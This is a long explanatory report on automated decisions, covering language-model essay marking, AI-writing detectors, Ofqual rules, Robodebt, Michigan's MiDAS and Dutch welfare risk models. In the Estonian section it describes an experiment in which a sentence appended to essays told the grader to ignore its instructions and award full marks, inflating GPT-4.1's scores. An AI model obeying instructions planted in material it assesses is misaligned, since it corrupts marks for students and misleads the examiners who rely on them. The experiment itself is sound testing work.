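All three models bunched their marks around 60. On average, they overmarked work that the human marker had given less than 50 by 11.6 marks and undermarked first-class work by 11.9, enough to lower an essay from 75 to 63 and drop it a degree class. Their marks were close to the human marker's for work between 60 and 64. When the official marks for two assignments were ten apart, the models' marks were only 2.5 to 3 apart.

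Some of this shrinkage is normal. An essay with an outstanding mark was probably marked a little generously, and a second human would on average place it nearer the middle. Older research cited by Corsi and colleagues found that the correlation between first and second markers in UK psychology degrees ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory courses. If both markers spread their marks equally widely, a ten-mark gap between two essays should shrink to roughly five to nine marks on average when a second person marks them. The models shrank it to less than three, so chance differences between human markers don't explain the whole effect.

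The researchers then tried adjusting Claude's marks. Adding 3.9 to every mark corrected its general harshness, raising kappa from 0.39 to 0.46 and cutting the average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised kappa further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6, because stretching moves wrongly placed essays further from their proper marks even as it moves well-placed ones closer.

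Combining the three models did not help much either. At each university, their weighted average was statistically indistinguishable from the best single model. Averaging cancels errors only when markers err in different directions, and here all three models erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, against 19% if their errors had been independent. They agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the lecturers. Averaging does save a university from guessing which model suits it, but agreement between models is weak evidence that a mark is right.

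All of these figures rest on a single official mark per assignment, so when a lecturer was too generous, all three models would look too harsh. The study's data can't separate this effect from model error, or show whether the models did worse at Manchester Metropolitan because the marking there was less consistent. A second, independent set of human marks would have settled much of this.

The human range of 0.47 to 0.93 is made up of correlations, and a kappa is normally lower than a correlation for the same pair of markers, so the table's kappas look worse beside that range than they should. On rank correlation, the fairer comparison, the best model at Cambridge was within the human range and the best models at the other two universities were just below it. But the bottom of the human range is a low standard, because two markers who agree only that much often disagree about which student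 wrote the better essay.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since March 2026, and the same numbers may not apply to them. But smaller studies in 2024 and 2025 had already found the bunching in older models, so it has persisted through several rounds of improvement. The average direction of the error is less consistent. The three models here marked slightly below the lecturers, while the research reported in Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) found that AI tools typically give higher marks than people.

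### Estonia's school-leaving essays

The Estonian study is more favourable to machine marking. Karjus and colleagues tested five models, all now old, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,545 essays from the 2024 trial run of the country's digital exams. Ninth-graders wrote 781 of the essays and twelfth-graders 764, and two human assessors scored each one. Estonian has only about 900,000 native speakers, so models have had far less text to train on than in English.

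For the ninth grade, the models' totals differed from the average of the two assessors' totals by 2.7 to 4.2 points out of 27. For the twelfth grade, where the exam requires more abstract argument, the differences were 3.4 to 5.0 points. GPT-4.1 gave twelfth-graders 4.7 points too many on average, and a stricter prompt reduced the excess only to 4.3. On the language criteria, such as punctuation, older statistical tools that count errors did at least as well as the language models.

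The paper concludes that machine scores were comparable to human ones, "always staying within the human score range", but between 36% and 68% of the models' totals fell inside that range. For each essay, the range ran from the sum of the lower of two assessors' scores on each criterion to the sum of the higher scores. A third human assessor would also have scored some essays outside the range, but the study didn't include one, so we don't know how often this would have happened.

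One argument for machine help is the record of Estonia's existing exam. Two assessors independently mark each twelfth-grade essay, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than 30%. That happened for 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Students who appealed won a higher score in 51% of 69 cases in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024. Few students appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest grievances, but their success rate suggests that some students who didn't appeal also had the wrong score.

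Unlike human assessors, language models can also be manipulated by instructions written into an essay. The researchers added one sentence to the end of 100 essays, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and award full marks. GPT-4.1's totals rose by 6.4 points on average, and every essay gained at least 2. A person who read the essay would notice the sentence, and developers are working on defences, but a system in which nobody reads the essays is vulnerable to this trick. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave full marks to 19 of 20 exam essays it had written itself, and gave students' essays an average of 18 points. The result may partly reflect a bias towards its own style.

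### Style and first language

Rewarding style can also disadvantage particular groups of students. Corsi and colleagues measured 33 features of each assignment, mostly to do with vocabulary, sentence structure and error. The human marks were reliably linked to five of them and the averaged machine marks to 20. Complex sentences went with higher machine marks but had no detectable link with human ones. Writing style depends partly on schooling and mother tongue, so a marker that rewards it more heavily may favour students who had better schooling or are writing in their first language.

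Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a language model on essays from TOEFL, an English exam that many universities require of foreign applicants. He fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 on 480 marked essays and ran it on 12,100 others, 1,100 from each of 11 first languages, on topics that were not in the training set. The public data place each essay only in a low, medium or high band. The model chose the right band 78% of the time, with a kappa of 0.70, and was off by two bands on only two essays. GPT-3 without fine-tuning had reached a kappa of 0.39 on the same essays, so marked examples seem to help a good deal.

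Within every band, however, the model gave higher scores to writers whose first language was German, French, Italian or Spanish than to writers whose first language was Chinese, Japanese or Korean. The gap was 0.2 to 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Among essays that human raters had placed in the low band, the model moved 52% of the European group's up a band, but only 34% of the East Asian group's. It kept 86% of German speakers' high-band essays in that band, compared with 52% of Japanese speakers'.

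This gap does not yet prove bias. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', so German speakers within any one band probably sit nearer its top, and a perfect marker would also score them somewhat higher. Gayed raises the same possibility and cannot rule it out without the raters' original scores. He also tested whether the model favoured languages that were common in its fine-tuning essays, and found that it didn't. Korean and Spanish speakers had written almost equal numbers of those essays, but the model's scores leaned against Korean speakers and towards Spanish speakers. An exam board that holds the original scores could find out how much of the gap is bias, and should do so before using such a model to mark borderline candidates.

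### Machine scores in official exams

Texas was an early adopter of computer scoring on a large scale. In 2024 its education agency began using an engine to score most written answers in the state's school tests, after training it on about 3,000 answers scored by people. The agency planned to have people rescore about a quarter of the answers, including those with low-confidence scores, and expected to save at least $15 million a year.

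AI scoring gave wrong results to about 1,400 essays in Massachusetts's 2025 school tests. The state learned of the error because it had sent out the essays with their preliminary scores, and a teacher in Lowell who read them together noticed that her pupils' scores didn't match their work. The testing contractor then rescored the affected essays.

England would probably not allow the Texas arrangement. *Principles of AI use in marking*, a January 2026 working paper from the exam regulator Ofqual, says that using AI as the only means of determining a student's mark breaks Ofqual's rules. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains that Ofqual defines an assessor as "a person" who makes judgements about a learner's attainment, so software cannot be one. Ofqual treats computer marking against a fixed scheme written by experts, as with multiple-choice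 answers, differently because it does not count this as AI. Ofqual revised its AI policy in July 2026, but its approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

As of December 2026, AI may help with marking school and vocational qualifications in England, but a person must decide the mark. NCFE, which awards vocational qualifications, tells its assessors to review every submission in full and acknowledges that this may use up some of the time saved. In its working paper, Ofqual sees no efficiency gain if a person properly reviews every answer. Saving money depends on people reading less of the work, which leaves more room for automation bias.

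The case for loosening the rule comes from the industry. e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* says that human markers tire and their standards drift, which is why exam boards already use double marking and moderation. It cites a project in which AI marks agreed with the benchmark more than 91% of the time across tens of thousands of responses, with low-confidence answers sent to people. The association doesn't describe the questions, and 91% agreement would be much less impressive on one-word answers than on essays. The referral step also needs checking, because when Corsi and colleagues asked their three models how confident they were in each mark, the answers were uninformative. Other ways of estimating confidence may work better, but a board that relies on referral has to show that the answers it refers are the ones with wrong marks.

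Ofqual also has an objection that better accuracy would not remove. It argued in Tes, a magazine for teachers, that students legitimately expect trained examiners to mark their exams using expert judgement.

### Academic judgement

Ofqual's rule does not cover university degrees, and each university sets its own policy. According to Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), university working groups usually propose that the model marks the work first and an academic then checks the mark and signs it off. Jim Dickinson, who wrote the article, thinks universities have overlooked what this could do to their legal position.

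The Higher Education Act 2004 bars the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), which handles student complaints in England and Wales, from considering matters of academic judgement. Courts have also long refused to say what mark a student deserves. A student who thinks her essay was worth 65 and not 58 therefore has nowhere outside the university to take that argument. But the OIA defines academic judgement as a matter "where the opinion of an academic expert is essential", and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. Dickinson argues that a student can dispute whether an expert ever formed a view of her work, though not the view itself. The OIA can look into who or what decided the mark, because that is a question of fact.

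On that reasoning, a mark that a model produced and nobody reconsidered is an automated decision and should lose the protection. If the lecturer reads the essay and settles on a mark before looking at the model's, the protection should hold. The difficult case, and probably the common one, is a lecturer who sees the model's mark of 58, skims the essay and signs. The OIA's definition does not specify how much reading makes the judgement hers, so a university that wants to keep the protection would be wise to have markers record their own mark before they see the model's.

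An OIA case summary from July 2025 suggests how a complaint might go. An MBA student argued that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation, and the university denied it. The OIA found it reasonable to believe the marker's account of the marking over a detection tool's result. Where AI is officially part of the marking, the marker's account will be different.

### Software that accuses students

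In the MBA case a student used detection software against a university. Usually teachers use it to accuse students of handing in AI-written work. In England, a student who uses AI for coursework without disclosing it can lose the entire GCSE or A level, as Ofqual's head warned in Tes' *Ofqual* (2026).

Detectors estimate how closely a text resembles machine writing, and plain, predictable prose by a person can resemble it too. When OpenAI released its own detector in 2023, it reported that the tool caught 26% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If 200 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, a tool with those rates would flag 52 of them and 72 human-written ones, so 58% of the flagged essays would be human work. OpenAI withdrew the detector within months. The same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 TOEFL essays by non-native speakers and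 found an average false positive rate of 61%, while the tools made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Detectors have changed since then, but a school that uses one needs to know its current false positive rate, particularly for students writing in a second language.

Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026) advises exam boards on what counts as reasonable steps against cheating with AI. According to Digital Watch's summary, *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*, boards may use detection tools as one source of evidence but should not decide a case on them alone, because the tools produce false positives and false negatives.

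Australian Catholic University stopped using Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025, after a year in which it had referred thousands of students for suspected misconduct, mostly over AI. One of them, a final-year nursing student, waited about six months for the university to clear her. During that time, when she was applying for her first nursing jobs, her transcript showed her results as withheld.

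## Robodebt and Michigan's automated fraud findings

Between July 2015 and November 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government told about 433,000 current and former benefit recipients that they owed it money, based on a computer's estimate of their past income. Like the schools that rely on AI detectors, the government left the accused to prove the accusation wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency had started a similar system in October 2013, but its software also accused people of fraud. The main mistake in both systems was a simple division, which did not involve machine learning.

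### Income averaging

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the payment falls in fortnights when they earn more. The tax office holds yearly totals. The Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid the benefits, compared the two. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, lists the steps:

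1. DHS took a person's pay for the year from tax office records.
2. The program spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.
3. The program compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, DHS invited the person to show that they had not under-reported.
5. If the person failed to show this, DHS demanded repayment of the benefit that the supposed extra income would have reduced.

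Priya, a hypothetical recipient, earns A$2,000 a fortnight in a warehouse for half the year. Then the job ends, and she spends the other half on benefits with no other income.

| | Fortnights 1–13 (working, no benefits) | Fortnights 14–26 (on benefits) | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$26,000 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$26,000 |
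| Error per fortnight | −A$1,000 | +A$1,000 | A$0 |

The program has the right total for the year but the wrong figure for every fortnight. Priya truthfully reported no income while on benefits, but the program counts A$1,000 of undeclared pay in each of those 13 fortnights, or A$13,000 in total. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned (the real rules were more complicated), she gets a demand for A$6,500. The program also understates her income by A$13,000 in the first half of the year, but that doesn't help her because she claimed nothing then.

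Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But many benefit recipients have casual, part-time or intermittent work, as Justice Murphy pointed out in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), and people often claim benefits because their pay has stopped. A mismatch with tax records was a fair reason to look at someone's file, much as other agencies use risk scores to select people for investigation, but DHS treated it as proof of a debt.

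### Who had to prove what

DHS had compared its files with tax records for years before Robodebt. The older system found roughly 300,000 possible discrepancies a year, and staff investigated about 20,000 of them. They seldom used averaging, and usually only with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in an Australian lawyers' magazine. The new plan projected 866,857 interventions and savings of about A$1 billion, which left little time for a person to check each file.

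Robodebt applied averaging automatically and took compliance officers out of the process, according to passages from the 2023 report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme that Self-Employed Australia, a contractors' association, reprinted in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The commission named the removal of people from the process as a key cause of the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*.

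Normally, whoever claims a debt has to show that it exists, but DHS made recipients disprove its estimates. The debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so someone who heard from DHS in 2016 might have needed payslips from a casual job five years earlier, perhaps from a business that had since closed. If she sent nothing, the estimate became a debt, even if she had never seen the letter or could not understand it.

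The government then collected the money from benefit payments, tax refunds and bank accounts (Justice Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). It unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion and recovered about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. The Federal Court heard from recipients who had contemplated suicide, and from a mother who said her son had killed himself after a demand for money he did not owe. Justice Beach wrote that many deaths connected to the debts had been documented.

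Some of the 433,000 people did owe money, such as the 13,000 or so who had paid more than their actual debt. A further 202,000 or so members of the class action had debts that officials worked out from payslips and bank statements, and the court thought their claims weak. Checking actual earnings did turn up overpayments. It is unknown how often averaging got the answer badly wrong, though the Royal Commission found its results "frequently inaccurate".

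### The warnings and how officials handled them

In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with social security law. In February 2015 DHS sent the plan to Scott Morrison, then the social services minister and later prime minister. The Royal Commission found that DHS acknowledged in this document that new legislation was needed. On 25 March 2015 a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

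By the end of 2016 the press and the public were questioning the debts, and in January 2017 DHS paused the program. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, opened an inquiry and concluded in April 2017 that the program complied with the law. DHS resumed the program and ran it for another two and a half years.

According to the Royal Commission, officials falsely told the Ombudsman's office that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal, and withheld the instructions it was based on. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson of DSS had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that Mark Withnell, a DHS manager, had intentionally misled DSS officers while they were preparing the Cabinet submission. It classed both as serious corrupt conduct but referred neither person for prosecution, because their key admissions were not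 admissible in a criminal trial. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct.

Appeals did not stop averaging either. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, rejected the method in numerous cases, but each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and DHS kept using averaging on everyone else. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that officials alert senior staff to tribunal cases that raise significant legal issues, and that the tribunal publish important first-instance rulings on benefits. It also proposed a legal duty for agencies to help the Ombudsman.

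### The 2019 case and the settlements

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior barrister, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. In November the government conceded *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case that Victoria Legal Aid had brought in the Federal Court, and agreed to orders declaring a debt calculated by averaging tax data unlawful. It announced that it would no longer raise debts without evidence such as payslips.

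The law firm Gordon Legal had filed a class action the same month. Under the 2021 settlement, the government paid A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of withdrawing the debts and refunding the A$751 million. Murphy called the scheme a "massive failure of public administration", but he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials actually knew it was unlawful.

The Royal Commission's hearings produced that kind of evidence, and Gordon Legal appealed the settlement in September 2024. A year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Rowland called this the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The new settlement covers a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong in which officials knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers. It also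 covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a recipient's death.

About 125,000 people will share the money, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. After A$35 million for the litigation funder, that comes to about A$3,500 each on average. Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying people who chose an individual assessment in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. (Services Australia is the new name of DHS.)

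Robodebt didn't save the government money. It was part of a package meant to save A$1.5 billion over five years, but it cost government agencies A$971 million, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

### What Australia has legislated

Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal directly with automated decisions. Recommendation 17.1 is that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. The Commission said that people affected should have a clear route to a review, departments should explain on their websites in plain language that they use automation and how it works, and outside experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. Recommendation 17.2 is that the government consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. The Australian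 Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle.

As of December 2026, Parliament has passed neither the framework nor a law creating the audit body. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025, and in July 2026 the government gave the attorney-general the job of developing a framework, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill on 7 September to carry out both recommendations. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), a report on her website, the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is working on its own safeguards.

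In its consultation paper *Use of automated decision making by government*, Australia's Attorney-General's Department counted 46 instances of primary legislation with provisions that authorise automated decisions. Some include safeguards, while others only grant the power. From 10 December 2026, a 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act will require agencies and many companies to disclose in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make, or substantially help to make, significant decisions about people. The amendment does not give people a right to have those decisions reviewed.

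Government drafters have also tightened their practice. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) tells departments that a system needs express legislative authority if it makes administrative decisions itself. That rule would have forced the government to address openly in 2015 whether the law authorised Robodebt. But the rule covers only legality, and Parliament could have legalised averaging without making it any more accurate. Priya would still have received a demand for A$6,500, with less chance of a court cancelling it. The review rights and outside scrutiny in recommendation 17.1 address that problem, but they are still missing.

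The government is bringing back other automated penalties for jobseekers. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the employment department confirmed it would resume some of the most severe ones, more than two years after it began suspending them over a faulty IT system. The department says it is making the necessary IT changes and improving staff guidance and training. Advocates say it has not shown how it fixed the unlawful decisions.

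### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. The software also reopened old claims, some dating from 2007.

Employers in Michigan report wages by the quarter, but benefits depend on what a person earned each week, so the agency spread each quarter's wages evenly across its weeks. For example, if a claimant earned US$7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other seven, the agency would record her as working and earning US$600 a week for all 13 weeks.

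A mismatch like this suggests, at most, that someone was paid too much. Fraud also requires intent, which wage records can't show. MiDAS inferred intent from a multiple-choice questionnaire, as a federal appeals court described in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software sent it to claimants, often through an online account, and recorded fraud if they did not reply within ten days or picked certain answers. Someone who had found a new job and stopped claiming had little reason to log in. Michigan could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount.

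After the agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015, it reviewed the old ones in stages, and the quoted error rates come from different groups of cases. The figures below come from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017), and the State of Michigan's announcement of the final results.

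| Review | Cases reviewed | Who made the original finding | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22,427 | Computer alone | 93% |
| Interim result, May 2017 | 14,454 of about 28,000 | Computer, with some staff involvement | 47.5% |
| Final result, August 2017 | 22,589 | Computer, then an investigator | 44% |
| Final result, August 2017 | 40,195 | Computer alone | about 85% |
| Final result, all cases | 62,784 | Both kinds | 70% |

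The 85% is calculated from the published totals. Michigan reversed about 44,000 fraud findings, and about 9,900 of those were in cases that had gone to an investigator. That leaves about 34,100 reversals among the 40,195 findings that had not. The widely cited 93% is therefore probably a little high for the automated findings as a whole, but a reversal rate of 85% still means the system was unreliable.

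These are all false discovery rates, so they do not measure how often MiDAS misjudged claims overall or how much real fraud it missed. The final review also excluded people who had appealed.

A person whose fraud finding was reversed may still have owed money. The state said that in most of the final reversals, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. In the interim results, however, 72% of reversals involved quarterly wages that the agency had averaged. If the averaged wages were the only evidence, there may have been no overpayment. In either case, the fraud finding on which the penalty depended was false.

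Fraud findings that involved staff had an error rate of 44%, compared with about 85% for those that didn't. The gap doesn't cleanly measure what staff contributed, because the cases sent to investigators may have been different to begin with. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate for fraud findings that an investigator had handled. Automation bias may partly explain the errors, particularly where staff had only the same averaged wages to go on. Experiments on reviewers have tested how strong this bias is.

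Michigan promised US$20.8 million in refunds. In February 2017 it settled a federal lawsuit with an agreement that made the end of automated fraud findings binding, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). Claimants who sued for damages waited until 2022 for the state to agree to pay US$20 million. The agency has hired Deloitte to replace MiDAS under a US$78 million contract, according to the news site Bridge Michigan.

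### Failure without machine learning

Neither system was trained on past cases or used a hidden formula. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the Royal Commission treated Robodebt as a set of rigid business rules. A bias audit would probably have missed the main defect in both systems, because income averaging is unfair to people with irregular pay, whatever group they belong to.

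DHS would have caught the error if, before sending any letters, it had run a pilot that asked employers for the fortnightly pay of a few hundred recipients and counted how often the averaged figures were right. Michigan did the equivalent only after it had accused tens of thousands of people. If an agency must hold evidence of actual earnings before it claims a debt, it has to do this work in every case, and automation saves less. That is a poor argument against the rule, because much of Robodebt's saving came from not checking whether people owed anything.

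## Risk scoring in Dutch childcare benefits and Rotterdam welfare

Between 2004 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It made them repay thousands of euros, sometimes over tiny mistakes, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). From 2013 a statistical model helped choose which claims to check, but officials decided what parents owed and whether they had committed fraud. By contrast, Robodebt's program calculated debts itself and Michigan's recorded fraud. Because the Dutch model only supported officials' decisions, its share of the blame is harder to work out.

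About 583,000 households receive the Dutch childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of formal childcare. The tax office's benefits department pays within eight weeks of a claim, before it can check much, and recovers overpayments later. This made fraud easy and late corrections expensive. In one case, a gang registered people from Bulgaria at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. Politicians had been pressing for tougher checks since 2011, and the Bulgarian case led the department to focus on organised fraud.

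### How nationality entered the checks

The fullest account of the model is Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority. The model worked like this:

1. The department trained it on examples of correct and incorrect claims, using a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the nursery.
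2. The training produced a scorecard that gave points for each indicator.
3. Each month the model scored every new or changed claim between 0 and 1.
4. The 100 highest-scoring claims went to staff for a manual check. By the department's account, staff in principle checked everything above 0.8 and topped up with the next highest.

One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax office says it used this from 2013, and the regulator could confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. On the May 2018 scorecard, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1. The department's director said that not being Dutch raised the risk score but could never produce a high score on its own.

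Nationality is relevant to the benefit because a foreign parent must live in the Netherlands lawfully to receive it. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, so it gave foreigners who were entitled to the benefit the same points as those who were not. The regulator concluded that the nationality indicator was discriminatory, and unnecessary because a less intrusive check was possible. The department had already dropped it in October 2018, but only because it no longer helped to predict errors.

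The model treated anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch and did not use dual nationality. A separate team that investigated organised fraud, often at childcare agencies, did use it. After a police tip about an agency, for example, staff pulled data on every parent linked to it, including any second nationality. In two cases they requested a list of all claimants of a particular nationality. In July 2013 someone also ordered monthly counts of claimants by nationality. The regulator could not establish whether these continued, because an employee had deleted the queries, citing privacy law.

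In July 2017 the tax office told the regulator that it did not select claims by nationality. The director admitted in April 2019 that this statement was wrong or incomplete.

### From a score to full repayment

Marta is a fictional mother with Portuguese nationality who lives lawfully in Utrecht. Her childcare costs €12,000 a year. The benefit covers €10,000 and she pays the rest. When she changes her hours, the model scores her claim again. Her nationality, the distance to her nursery and several other indicators bring the score to 0.83.

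The department holds back Marta's new payment and passes her file to an official, who cannot see which indicators raised the score. He asks for contracts, invoices and bank statements. Marta can prove that she paid €1,700 of her €2,000 share, but not the last €300. He decides that she was entitled to nothing and stops the benefit, and the tax office demands the whole €10,000 back.

If the office had subtracted only the unproven cost, she would have been entitled to five-sixths of €11,700, or €9,750, and would owe €250. The other €9,750 of her debt comes from the all-or-nothing rule. The tax office read the law as requiring full repayment if a parent could not prove she had paid her whole share, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld that reading for years. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and allowed proportionate repayment. This required no change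 to the statute, so judges and officials could have softened the rule much earlier.

Officials made things worse in ways that neither the model nor the repayment rule required. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter from the minister in charge of compensation, lists five practices that count as bias against a parent:

- stopping the benefit without assessing the individual case
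- demanding too many documents
- running a "zero tolerance" investigation
- failing to ask for a document that was missing
- refusing or cutting the benefit over the slightest irregularity

Marta would have owed the same debt if the department had picked her file at random, because the same official would have applied the same rule. The model made foreign parents more likely to face such a debt. But if staff checked only about 100 of the files it selected each month, or 1,200 a year, it cannot have selected most of the victims. Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom that investigated a later Dutch model, also describes the extent of the childcare model's role as unclear.

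Reformers usually ask for a manual check as a safeguard. Marta had one, but it did not protect her, because the official didn't know why he had been given her file and applied a rule that penalized any gap.

### Victims, costs and penalties

By 31 December 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as victims, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000, and the average award is about €40,400. Social workers took more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes, though that figure doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

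The count is not an error rate for the model or for the officials. In June 2026, NL Times relayed a report by the newspaper NRC that the ministry had paid at least 20,000 people who were not victims (*Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). The minister rejected this. Part of the dispute concerns parents whose benefit the office stopped because they had supposedly not replied to its letters. She argues that mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, and she will not reopen settled cases. Leaving them closed spares parents more uncertainty, but it also means nobody will find out whether NRC's number is right.

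The repair had cost about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025, including about €1.7 billion in basic compensation, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026). The total budget was €11.3 billion in March 2026, and by October it was heading for €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. The compensation scheme has been slow and sometimes wrong. It turned down 14,805 parents at a quick first check, then recognised them after a full assessment that included their own account. Courts set the compensation agency 17,937 deadlines, and it missed 14,083. The government wants to finish paying by the end of 2027 but is expected to miss that target too, Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for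 harm to the children of one victim, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, parliamentary questions by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026).

A parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. In 2024, a second inquiry described the authorities as "blind to people, blind to justice and blind to people's rights".

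The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million over its use of nationality. In 2022 it fined the finance ministry €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters that covered more than childcare benefit, according to Dutch News' *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022). The fines moved public money from one part of the state to another, and together they total less than a thousandth of the compensation budget.

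### Inside Rotterdam's welfare score

Rotterdam's model is the best-documented system of this kind because the city released both the code and the model itself. Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years asking governments across Europe for details of their fraud models, and no other government supplied both. Rotterdam refused to release the training data, but later accidentally included it, without names or addresses, in the source code of charts it sent.

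Rotterdam had about 30,000 people on welfare. From 2017 to 2021 it ranked them using a model built with the consultancy Accenture, and each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 with the highest risk scores. Some had to send in bank statements. Investigators visited others at home and reportedly counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there.

The model was trained on data about people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud". The fraud label included honest mistakes. The model consisted of 500 decision trees. Each tree sorted a person by up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman, and assigned a value. Each new tree was built to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and the combined values became a score between 0 and 1.

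Rotterdam's welfare risk model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, past relationships, money problems and caseworkers' impressions, such as comments on a person's appearance. About 20 inputs concerned language. These can serve as proxies for ethnicity, because welfare recipients whose Dutch is poor often have a migrant background. Nationally, 51% of people on municipal benefits have a non-Western migration background, and 9% have a Western one.

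To isolate the effect of an input such as Dutch proficiency, the reporters made two copies of the whole dataset that differed only in that input. Everyone had poor Dutch in one copy and good Dutch in the other. They then ran both copies through the model and counted how many people in each passed the city's threshold, the top 10% of scores.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Poor Dutch against good Dutch | 2.22 times as likely to be flagged |
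| Women against men | 1.25 times as likely |
| Mothers with money problems against men with the opposite traits | almost 3 times as likely |
| Migrant mothers against single Dutch men | more than 5 times as likely |

The impact ratio for language is 1 ÷ 2.22, or 0.45. The language inputs caused the gap, because the people in both copies were otherwise identical.

Caseworkers were less likely to have written a comment under headings such as "attitude" for people with weak Dutch. The missing comment slightly raised the risk score of the migrant worker the reporters had invented.

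Age had the largest effect on the model's risk scores, and young people scored highest. But the training data included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

Rotterdam found its model only 50% more accurate than picking people at random. Random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases. If "50% more accurate" means 50% more breaches found per investigation, about 32% of the people flagged had broken a rule and 68% had not. Investigators using the model would then have found roughly 105 more cases per 1,000 investigations than they would have by random selection.

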